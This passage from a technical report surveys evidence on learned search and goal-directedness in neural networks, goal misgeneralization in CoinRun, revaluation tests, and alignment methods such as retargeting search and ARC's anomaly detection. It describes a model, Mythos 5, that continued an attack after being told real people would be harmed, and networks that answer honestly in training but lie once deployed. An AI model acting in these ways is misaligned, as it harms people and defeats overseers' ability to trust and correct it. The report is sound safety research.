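Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed this help. They trained a network of the same size to output a move directly, with no list of legal moves, and tested it on kinds of position they had excluded from training. All its moves were legal on familiar positions, and about 97% were legal on shuffled starting positions. On puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, 99.6% of its moves were legal,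 and it chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on familiar puzzles. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. In full games of two chess variants, the network was weaker than programs that search.

The network had learned the rules well enough to apply them to strange boards. Its judgment of which moves are good was nearly as reliable as usual on the unfamiliar puzzles, but it failed on the boards full of knights. Both an amortized player and one that searches internally but evaluates positions poorly could be expected to fail on the positions least like their training data, so the test doesn't show which kind of player the network is.

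The chess and Sokoban systems each have a different mixture of the four parts:

| | Candidates | Evaluation | Selection | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Competing path segments | Strength of activation | Mutual suppression | No separate one found; target channels come closest |
| Leela's network | Partly separate features for different moves | Look-ahead mixed with a preference for safety | Late layers, which can override the look-ahead | No single one found |
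| Chess network trained to rate moves | In outside code | In the network | In outside code | Chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish |

### Rhymes and regressions

A language model produces one token at a time, so planning would require it to prepare for words it hasn't reached yet. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this when it writes rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line, its activations included features for words that would complete the rhyme, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". So the model's choice of rhyme shaped the words that came before it.

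It is unclear how far this extends. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt in question, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input. In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine trained language models without any incentive to prepare information for later tokens. The models performed only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information useful for later tokens is also needed for the current one. Performance fell more in larger models, however, so planning may become more common with scale.

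The study of Qwen3 4B's verdicts found that activations can predict a model's later words without controlling them. Language models may also have overrides like Leela's. Sandmann and colleagues cite evidence that when a prompt contains false examples, a language model's middle layers can hold the correct answer and its late layers replace it.

A different line of research asks whether transformers run a learning algorithm internally. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. One proposal is that they do this by gradient descent within a single pass. Take examples $(x_i,y_i)$ that follow a linear rule, and suppose the network fits a weight vector $w$ to them by reducing the squared error. Starting from $w=0$, one step of gradient descent gives

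$$w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$w^{\top}x=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x).$$

After one step of gradient descent on a linear model whose weights start at zero, the prediction for a new input is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer computes that kind of sum, and several layers could carry out several steps of gradient descent. On this basis, von Oswald and colleagues described transformers as mesa-optimizers.

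The discussion below *Clarifying mesa-optimization* includes a good summary of the early evidence. One group trained a transformer to learn small neural networks from examples in its prompt, and it did about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the same examples. Another group decoded the fitted weights from a transformer's activations, more accurately in later layers. One side thought this was enough evidence that transformers do something close to gradient descent, while the other thought that was a hypothesis still to be tested.

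Later tests complicated the idea. On linear tasks, transformers improved from layer to layer faster than gradient descent would allow, at a rate closer to that of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi found that, in a language model trained on ordinary text, learning from the prompt and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples. Mittal and colleagues couldn't find a usable $z$ in a standard transformer on the same linear task, but the transformer could still be using gradient descent, because the prediction can be calculated without computing $w$ separately.

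Even if the proposal is right, it shouldn't worry an auditor much, because the objective would be to fit the examples in the prompt and the candidates would be settings of a small statistical model. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise note that in-context regression isn't agentic behaviour.

### When an auditor finds no search

Suppose an auditor examines a network with all these methods and finds no candidates, no comparison and no objective. How much this shows depends on how often the methods would succeed on a network that does search. If the auditor starts with a probability $h$ that the network searches, and the methods detect search in a fraction $d$ of the networks that have it and never raise a false alarm, then after a failed search the probability is

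$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d)+(1-h)}.$$

Starting from 50%, if a search finds nothing, a method that detects 80% of cases would lower the probability to 17%, while one that detects 20% would lower it only to 44%. Nobody knows the detection rate $d$ for large language models. Researchers could at least test new methods on the Sokoban network, whose mechanism is largely known. A method that misses that mechanism deserves little trust on other networks.

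The simplest explanation for failing to find an optimizer is that the network doesn't contain one. The network may be a collection of shortcuts, as critics of learned search expected. That would be reassuring about one kind of danger, but a network could still pursue a goal without searching, and an auditor needs different tests to detect that.

A second possibility is that the network does search, but in a form the auditor didn't recognise. Someone who looked for a tree of moves in the Sokoban network would find none, because the network grows paths from both ends and stores them as maps. People also compress their searches, by thinking about one threat at a time or skipping a familiar sequence of moves, and a network could do this with concepts that have no human names.

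The parts could also be spread across many layers. Lin and colleagues found three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that encode which square a bishop controls. Cutting the bishop's input to all three lowered the probability of the move that depended on the bishop only slightly, from 28.75% to 23.35%. Suppressing the same features more strongly lowered it to 0.7%. An auditor who tested one component at a time with weak interventions could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

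A third possibility is that the search takes place in the model's written reasoning, across many passes through the network. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of steps, which limits how much it can search. A model that writes out its reasoning can use the text as memory, so it can list some options, criticise them and choose one, even if each pass only suggests the next few words. An auditor who studied the passes one at a time would find a shortcut in each and miss the search they carry out together.

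This kind of search is easier to inspect because the candidates and the comparison are in plain language, though the objective may not be. For example, Mythos 5's written reasoning wasn't enough to determine why its judgments about the software maintainer were so one-sided.

Training can also build the results of written-out search into the weights. Sandmann and colleagues describe how developers train reasoning models on their own successful chains of thought, much as AlphaGo Zero's network trained on the results of its tree search. After enough of this training, the model may answer familiar problems at once but still write out a search for unfamiliar ones. An auditor who tested only familiar problems would then find no search in the text or the weights.

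## Testing for goals when no search is found

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without comparing plans. It switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A guided missile can be almost as simple. It may explicitly store its target's position, but its steering rule only has to turn it towards that position. Unlike a bottle cap, both devices correct for disturbances, such as an open window or a target that swerves.

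Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes mesa-search from mesa-control. A mesa-searcher is a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, with an internal search. A mesa-controller steers towards a goal by responding to what it observes, without searching. An auditor who finds no search has ruled out only mesa-search.

A mesa-controller can act much as a searcher would, because its rules can contain the results of searches that took place during training. This weakens the argument that controllers are less worrying because a system that never looks ahead can't work out a new way to get round its overseers. Limiting a network's computing power to leave no room for search wouldn't stop it from using the results of those earlier searches. Some networks also go on learning after training has fixed their weights, by storing what they observe in their activations. Demski takes this as a reason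 to worry about controllers too, since such a network can adapt to new situations. It's unclear how strong this reason is, because every policy that responds to observations does something similar, even a Pong program that reacts to the ball's movement.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Training can easily produce a network that competently pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

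They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in new conditions keeps its capabilities but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but that would be a failure of capability. Their formal definition therefore requires the behaviour to be more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward than if it is a device with no goal.

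The agent's score alone would have been misleading, because an agent on its way to the right-hand end often hits the coin by accident. In a later study of the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which could be mistaken for the score of an agent that pursues the coin and sometimes fails. The baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

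During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, so the reward favored neither goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. A mouse agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variation in training. It kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

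The reward also doesn't tell an auditor which wrong goal to expect. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, and when the experimenters reversed the ratio, they routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests. (Surplus keys are a handy sign that an agent is still capable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) counts them to check that low scores come from pursuing keys and not from general incompetence.)

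None of this requires search. A rule like "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the CoinRun agent's behavior, so an auditor who found no search inside the agent should not have been reassured.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes psychologists' standard test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenters then make one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness in a different place. Finally, they return the animal to the levers but supply no pellets, so it can't learn from new results.

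If the animal now avoids the lever for the spoiled flavour, it must have some record of which lever leads to which pellet. If it presses both levers as before, it is relying on how rewarding each one used to be. Psychologists call the first kind of action goal-directed and the second a habit. Animals usually start out goal-directed, but long training can turn the action into a habit. In a revaluation test like this one, the experimenter changes what an outcome is worth and sees whether behaviour adjusts before any retraining.

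Suppose an agent can take a left path that pays 10 or a right path that pays 6, and the left payment then drops to 2. A planner that hears about the drop works out that 6 is more than 2 and goes right on the next trip. A learner with cached values stores one number for each path and, after each trip, moves that number a tenth of the way towards the payment it received. After $n$ more trips on the left, its value for the left path is

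$$V_n=2+8\times 0.9^{\,n}.$$

This lowers the learner's value for the left path to 9.20 after one trip, 6.25 after six and 5.83 after seven, so it needs seven trips before it prefers the right path. In a proper revaluation test it receives no rewards, so its value for the left path stays at 10 and it goes left every time.

The learner needs seven trips because its learning rate is 0.1. With a rate of 0.01 it would need 69, and with any rate above 0.5 it would need only one. A quick adjustment is therefore poor evidence of planning. The first choice after the change is the informative one, because the agent has not yet experienced the new payment.

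A network can make that choice correctly without planning. Suppose it was trained on thousands of versions of the two paths, each with different rewards that it could read at the start. It could then learn the rule "go left if the first number is bigger", which takes it directly from the description to an action. If it read that the left path's reward was now 2, it would go right. The test can distinguish planning from a habit formed under one set of rewards, but not from a habit of responding to descriptions of rewards. This is a serious limitation when testing language models, because their training text describes many kinds of changed circumstances.

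An auditor can make the test harder by announcing the change indirectly. If the left path leads to a copper dealer, the auditor could mention only that the price of copper has collapsed. A direct mapping would pass only if training had covered similar announcements, and nobody knows exactly what a large model's training covered.

### Habits that look like plans

The two-step task is a popular alternative that tests for planning on every trial. The subject chooses action A or action B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials the two are swapped. The subject then finds a reward with a probability that changes slowly over time.

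Trials with a rare transition help distinguish planning from the use of cached values. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in *b* and finds a reward. A learner with cached values credits A and chooses it again. A planner that knows how the task works will switch to B, because B usually leads to *b*. Researchers therefore read a switch after a rewarded rare transition as a sign of planning.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, works like a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that the training was model-free, meaning it adjusted the network towards actions that earned rewards without building a model of the task. Once trained, the network could learn new tasks of the same type with its weights fixed, and on the two-step task it behaved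 as if it were planning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), from the same group, had already reported this effect on a version of the task that rewards planning more than the usual one does. It described the behaviour as model-based "if interpreted following standard practice in neuroscience".

Akam and colleagues had already given reasons to doubt that practice. They simulated several agents on a simplified task in which the usual transition happens 80% of the time. One state pays off with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and from time to time these swap. One of their agents remembers only where the last trial ended and whether it found a reward there. Using model-free learning, it arrives at four fixed responses:

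| End of last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

If this agent chooses A, lands in *b* and finds a reward, it chooses B next, just as a planner would. But it maps the last trial directly to the next action, without consulting any record of where A and B lead. Outside the trials just after a swap, it should find a reward about 61% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an ordinary learner with cached values and 64.9% for the planner.

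Another of their agents is harder to tell from a planner. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate which state currently gives more reward, then follows a fixed habit for that state. It got about as much reward as the planner and behaved similarly, though fitting detailed models to the data could still separate the two. In this report's terms, the agent has a represented latent variable that feeds a habit. Wang and colleagues' network may have learned something similar, with the estimate in its activations and the habit in its weights. An auditor who found that estimate with a probe would have found a real belief but not a plan.

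*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes how to defeat these habits by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A usually leads to *b*. A reward in *a* then no longer reliably makes A the better choice. This works well for subjects whose habits assume fixed transitions. But a network trained across many such reversals could learn to estimate the current transitions and store an action for each combination of transitions and rewards. The auditor needs to test a change that the network hasn't practised, and even then one correct choice could be luck.

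### Revaluation and language-model agents

*CogBench* (2024) used the two-step task to score language models on how model-based their choices are. As in the original task, the usual transitions happen 70% of the time. Akam and colleagues found that planning hardly helps in the original task, where a simulated planner got a reward on 55.7% of trials and a learner with cached values on 55.8%. A high score on *CogBench*'s version could also come from habits like those Akam and colleagues described.

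A study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), comes a little closer to a revaluation test. It switched agents' goals during simulated tasks. In one task, agents managed an investment portfolio to make profits or to reduce emissions. Agents whose stated goal had drifted by the end almost always described a mixture of the old and new goals. That looks a little like a habit that continues after its purpose is gone, but the experimenters changed the agents' instructions, whereas a revaluation test keeps the instructions the same and changes the worth of an outcome. An agent's description of its goal may also differ from the goal its actions serve.

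As of late 2026, a full revaluation test on a language-model agent seems to exist only as a proposal. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe it in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* and base it on an experiment with people who have obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy volunteers did, but they more often kept responding for rewards they had been told were now worthless. They also knew less about which response earned which reward.

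In the machine version, experimenters would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards, one briefly and one at length. They would then make one reward worthless, either by telling the agents or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. If a copy kept responding for the worthless reward, they would check whether it had learned which response earned which reward. It couldn't adjust without having learned this, but if it had, a strong habit may be overriding the knowledge. In that case, silencing the pathway from cue to response should make the agent sensitive to the reward's value again.

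Schulz and Scheuber rely most on the silencing, because different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour in such a simple task. A language model might also behave as if it had a habit because it has read about habits. As a control, they would give a written account of the training to a copy of the model that had not gone through it. If that copy behaved the same way, reading about the training would be enough to explain the result. Silencing is possible only if the goal-directed and habitual parts of the network can be told apart, which nobody has shown for a large language model.

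The replays of Mythos 5's attack resemble a revaluation test that the model failed, since it kept attacking after the experimenters told it that the attack would affect real people. But a revaluation test only works if the change matters to the subject. Experimenters can safely assume that a rat dislikes being ill, but not that Mythos 5 placed much value on avoiding harm. They could learn more by devaluing the flag, for example by telling the model that somebody had already submitted it and that a second copy would earn nothing. A model that wanted the flag should then stop, while one acting from habit might continue.

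### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it. On this view, a mesa-controller can have goals as much as a mesa-searcher can. The paper's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

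Take a single decision with $k$ options. Let $U$ be the utility function that expresses the goal, $s$ the situation and $d$ the choice. An agent that pursues $U$ with reliability $\beta$, and is otherwise as random as possible, chooses $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\big).$$

The score for the actual policy $\pi$ uses whichever $\beta$ predicts it best:

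$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)\big]-\log\frac{1}{k}.$$

If a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise, the best prediction of its moves has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

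The score does not separate the two agents on the left and right paths, either before or after the payment drops. Before the drop, the planner and the learner with cached values always go left, and both score 0.69. After the drop, in a test without payments, the planner always goes right and scores 0.69 again. The learner keeps going left and gets the same score, because the measure also gives a high score for reliably choosing the worst option. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives such behaviour a negative score, which would separate the two agents after the drop. No version could separate them before it, because they behaved identically.

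Researchers can also use the measure to find a goal that nobody specified. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the official reward fell, because more policies could now succeed and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that reward. But when they used a neural network to find the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the official reward did.

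A search of this kind might have found "go right" in CoinRun if someone had run it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. A MEG score applies only to the conditions that produced it, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different places. The score also depends on which variables the auditor includes, so a goal involving an omitted variable could go unnoticed. By this measure, any policy with no randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so an auditor would learn little about a language model if the only variable were the text it writes.

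A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent may lack the goal or the task may be too hard for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests capability first. It then changes the layout of a grid without making the task harder or easier, since an agent that pursues its goal consistently should do about as well in each version.

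### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Goals matter to an auditor mainly because they help to predict what an agent will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much of this can be predicted from behaviour alone. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model, and that the model correctly predicts each action's effects in the training environment. The agent only has to behave as if it had such a model, so their results also apply to an amortized policy.

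One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Suppose the AI now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. The AI never saw in training how the other 60% of patients would respond at that blood pressure, and they may differ from the 40% in unobserved ways, such as fitness. Treatment 1 may therefore not be the better choice, even though it did better in training at that blood pressure.

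Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the training data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Their first theorem states when an observer can rule out a choice. In this simple case, let $q$ be the share of training patients with that blood pressure, and $p_d$ the share who have it and for whom treatment $d$ works. With the new drug, treatment $d$ must work for at least $p_d$ of patients and at most $p_d+1-q$. The observer can rule out treatment $d^*$ if, for some other treatment $d$,

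$$p_d>p_{d^*}+1-q.$$

Treatment 1 works for at least 0.4 of patients, but treatment 0 could work for as many as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. With the same success rates, the observer could rule it out if more than two thirds of the training patients had that blood pressure. The theorem is exact because whenever its condition fails, some models that fit the data favour $d^*$ and others don't.

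Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much behaviour is recorded.

All this assumes that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI has adopted a substitute goal, as the CoinRun agent did, the range of possibilities widens. The table gives the possible values of the AI's own estimate of how much better treatment 1 is than treatment 0, judged by its objective, on a scale from −1 to 1:

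| What the observer knows besides the behaviour | Possible preference for treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the AI's objective relates to patients' health | −1 to 1 |
| When a treatment works, the AI counts it as a success at least 90% of the time | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The AI's objective is that the treatment works | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| That objective and the AI's causal model | One value: 0.6 or −0.4 in the two models above |

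### What a located objective would add

From behaviour alone, an auditor can tell that a network reliably brings about some result in the conditions tested, and that it compensates for certain changes. If the result is harmful, the auditor can call the network dangerous, whatever produces that result. Good behaviour shows only that the network is safe in conditions like those tested, because a harmful goal may have led to the same behaviour there as a harmless one, as happened when the coin was at the end of the level.

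Finding the network's objective would help most when two goals lead to different behavior. An auditor who knew that the CoinRun agent's objective was to reach the right-hand end of the level could have predicted, before anyone moved the coin, that the agent would run past it. In the medical example, knowing the objective narrows the range from the one in the table's first row to the one in the third. The remaining uncertainty is about what the AI believes, so the auditor also needs its world model, or at least its beliefs about the new conditions.

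The auditor must also show that the objective controls the network's choices. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the two learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor moved right, while the critic assigned high value to a particular location. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been wrong about what guided the actor's moves.

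Language-model agents show a similar split. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models navigate a small grid. The models saw only the adjacent squares but kept a record of earlier ones, and they often went back and forth between the same squares. A linear probe on their activations could usually pick out the best move, even when the model chose a worse one. The probe was right and the model wrong in 34 to 58% of states, depending on the model, and the reverse happened in less than 2%.

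The researchers had trained the probe on correct answers, so it may have done some of the comparison itself. But it also worked when the agent had to go round an obstacle and simple distance to the goal favoured the wrong move. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had only limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices, which is a stronger reason for caution. Luo and colleagues influenced choices more successfully with changes modelled on how activations naturally differ when one action is better than another. In a simulated web shop, using the probe to decide when to apply such changes raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. An auditor looking for a network's objective needs the direction that best controls its choices, which here was not the direction that best revealed an action's value.

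## Choosing an alignment strategy while the question is open

Developers will keep training networks before auditors can explain how each one works, so they have to choose safety measures without knowing whether a network has a world model, a few readable variables or only shortcuts. Some of the most ambitious measures require people to separate the network into parts, so that they can keep one and replace another. Reporters and lie detectors require a single decodable variable. A few approaches are meant to work on any network, and one proposal avoids the uncertainty by building the parts separately from the start.

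### Giving a search a new target

If a network contains a search process with a separate objective, researchers could overwrite that objective. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this retargeting the search. Researchers would find the search process and the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then rewire the search to target that concept. The goal that training produced would no longer matter, because they would have replaced it.

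In the vault, this would mean changing a planner to rank plans by the chance of D (the diamond is there) instead of the chance that the camera shows a diamond. The edit needs a search whose objective can be replaced and a variable for D to use in the new objective. A network trained only on the camera might plan very well and still have no such variable.

Wentworth therefore assumes that the search can accept a new target. He also assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly that different systems learning about the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that even if a network has concepts for the things people care about, those concepts could be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept may be good enough for prediction but bad to maximize, because a strong search will look for cases that fit the concept but aren't what people meant.

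A critic in the comments on Wentworth's essay doubted that a search would still work well if given a new target. A network that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. If it compares only ten, most of the work went into suggesting those ten, and training will have tuned the suggestions to the old goal.

The search algorithm A*, for example, always extends the route with the smallest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Suppose a robot in a long corridor has estimates for a destination ten steps to the right, and somebody moves the destination to ten steps to the left without updating the estimates. Every square on the way to the old destination has a total of 10, while a square $k$ steps to the left has a total of $10+2k$. The algorithm will therefore examine about 20 squares on the right before it reaches the new destination.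 With correct estimates, it would go straight there.

Wentworth replied that a general searcher can make new estimates for itself by ignoring some constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight-line distance to any destination. He also pointed out that people can take on new targets. One person he knew had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderated debates and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. The critic accepted that a network could have a general search that calls itself on subproblems, but still expected capable systems to depend much more on training in particular domains.

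The networks examined so far partly support the critic, since even the Sokoban network's planning had no clearly separate objective. Wentworth suggests that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That is too optimistic if a mesa-controller can pursue a harmful goal using rules already learned in training. Even if the method works, Wentworth wouldn't rely on it for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

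### Keeping the world model and replacing the rest

Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that reading and editing a system's world model would be enough to align it, even if its plans and goals remained opaque. People could define a goal in terms of D instead of camera pictures, then fine-tune the system towards that goal. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy on it, so the new system wouldn't inherit the old one's goals. Or they could write a search program by hand that plans with the extracted model.

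All of this requires the world model to be separable and to have a consistent format. Ruthenis expects both, because many parts of a capable agent have to use the same facts. An AI that plays chess and also argues with people can keep a separate model for each activity until somebody argues with it during a game. An angry opponent may then play worse, and losing may make the opponent harder to persuade, so each model needs information from the other.

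Ruthenis admits that the evidence from language models is mixed. When researchers edited a model's weights to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Editing a fact about cheese didn't change what the model wrote about particular cheeses. He suspects that researchers haven't yet found the world model in such systems and that the systems weren't capable enough to need a unified one. The editing method may also be partly responsible. Slocum and colleagues found that false facts spread much further when planted by training on documents than when planted by editing, so connections between facts can exist even when an edit doesn't spread through them.

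If researchers can't find a network's world model in its weights, they might recover part of it from behaviour by giving the network either-or goals, as Richens and colleagues do. That would give them probabilities for states they can already name, but not the network's own concepts, which are the main attraction of Ruthenis's proposal.

Errors in an extracted model matter more when someone uses it to plan. Suppose the model correctly gives 999 honest plans a 0.90 chance of keeping the diamond safe, but gives one tampering plan 0.95 when the true figure is 0.02. The model is wrong about only one plan in a thousand, but a planner that picks the plan with the highest number will choose that one every time. If the model has no variable for D at all, the planner can only choose plans by how the picture will look, which brings back the original problem.

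Reporters and lie detectors need only one readable variable, however untidy the rest of the network is, but they still return an answer when that variable is missing. Even a partly reliable reading can help. Wentworth's critic gave the example of debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A tool that shows only that one debater is thinking about making pathogens gives the judge something to act on, though it is too crude for retargeting a search.

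### Asking whether an output has its usual cause

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to catch tampering without locating D. The first step is to explain, from the network's weights and inputs, why it predicts a diamond in trusted cases, where the camera showed a diamond and the diamond was there. When a new plan also leads to a predicted diamond, the method checks whether the same explanation covers it. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the usual reason it stays the same, that light is reflecting from an object that stayed put, no longer applies.

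For a network output $f(x)$ and a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference between $f(x^*)$ and the average output can be put down to the things that explain variation among trusted cases. A very simple forecaster shows how this could work:

$$f(x)=0.35+0.6\,x_{\text{door}}+0.6\,x_{\text{lens}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{door}}$ is the strength of the door, from 0 to 1, and $x_{\text{lens}}$ is 1 if the plan includes taping a photograph over the lens and 0 otherwise. No trusted plan involves touching the lens, and the average door strength in those plans is 0.5, so their average forecast is 0.65. A plan with the strongest door gets 0.95, and the door accounts for the whole rise of 0.30. A plan with the weakest door and a photograph also gets 0.95, but the door lowers the forecast by 0.30 and the photograph raises it by 0.60. The auditor should investigate this second plan because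 its rise comes from $x_{\text{lens}}$, which was 0 in every trusted plan.

This forecaster is a direct mapping, but the method still flags the right plan, which is its great advantage over a reporter. However, it would also flag a plan that used a new kind of lock. An auditor needs to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty, and can't do this using the trusted cases alone. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, an ARC researcher listed false positives among the objections that worried him most.

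ARC hoped that the method would also catch deception. A network might predict honestly in training because honesty helps it survive, then start lying once it is in use. Its answers would vary because of its beliefs during training and because of its strategy afterward, and ARC hoped to detect that change. But one could also explain both periods by saying that the network always gives whichever answer serves its goal. Under that explanation, the first lie has the same cause as the honest answers. The method can work only if the explanation distinguishes causes finely enough to separate the lies from the honest answers.

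Nobody can yet produce explanations like these for a large network, so experiments use statistical substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, adapted the models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. They used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising "Alice". The trusted data were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with new names of both kinds.

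Their most successful detector looked for directions in which the test activations varied more than the trusted ones. It had a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked on every task and model. The most successful one also used the unlabelled test data, so it is better suited to improving a filter over time than to catching the first dangerous case. Detectors that used only trusted data did somewhat worse.

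The detector worked about as well on questions where the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer. For Mistral, the AUROC was 0.926 on those questions and 0.964 on the others. A method meant to detect a different route to the same output should work in both cases. But the detector could still be responding to the names. With a simpler detector, adding more names usually made the task harder, often much harder, which suggests that detectors had relied on the names in the original version.

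### ARC's turn from anomalies to estimates

ARC has since concentrated on finding explanations and using them to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the goal of doing this better than running the network on random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and analysis of the network shows they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million samples, while seeing all three conditions hold at once would take about $10^{18}$.

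ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its matching sampling principle, there is always an explanation, at most about as large as the network, that lets an algorithm estimate average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computing. The algorithm must not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones, since a deceptive network may behave well on exactly the inputs people check. People don't have to understand the explanation. It could describe a world model or a collection of shortcuts, so in principle this strategy doesn't depend on which one training produced.

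ARC also wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, instead of starting from the finished weights. A finished network might in principle be like a sufficiently well-scrambled program, whose code reveals nothing about how it works beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If building the explanation took as many resources as training the network, the total would double, which *Competing with sampling* describes as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

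So far, the successes have been on simple systems. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on random networks of a basic type, when averaged over many settings of the weights. Training adds structure that is much harder to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* collects models that still lack explanations, even though each has fewer than 1,500 weights.

Anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC described it as "mostly on the back burner" and wrote that nobody had managed to turn it into a precise mathematical conjecture. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic about it.

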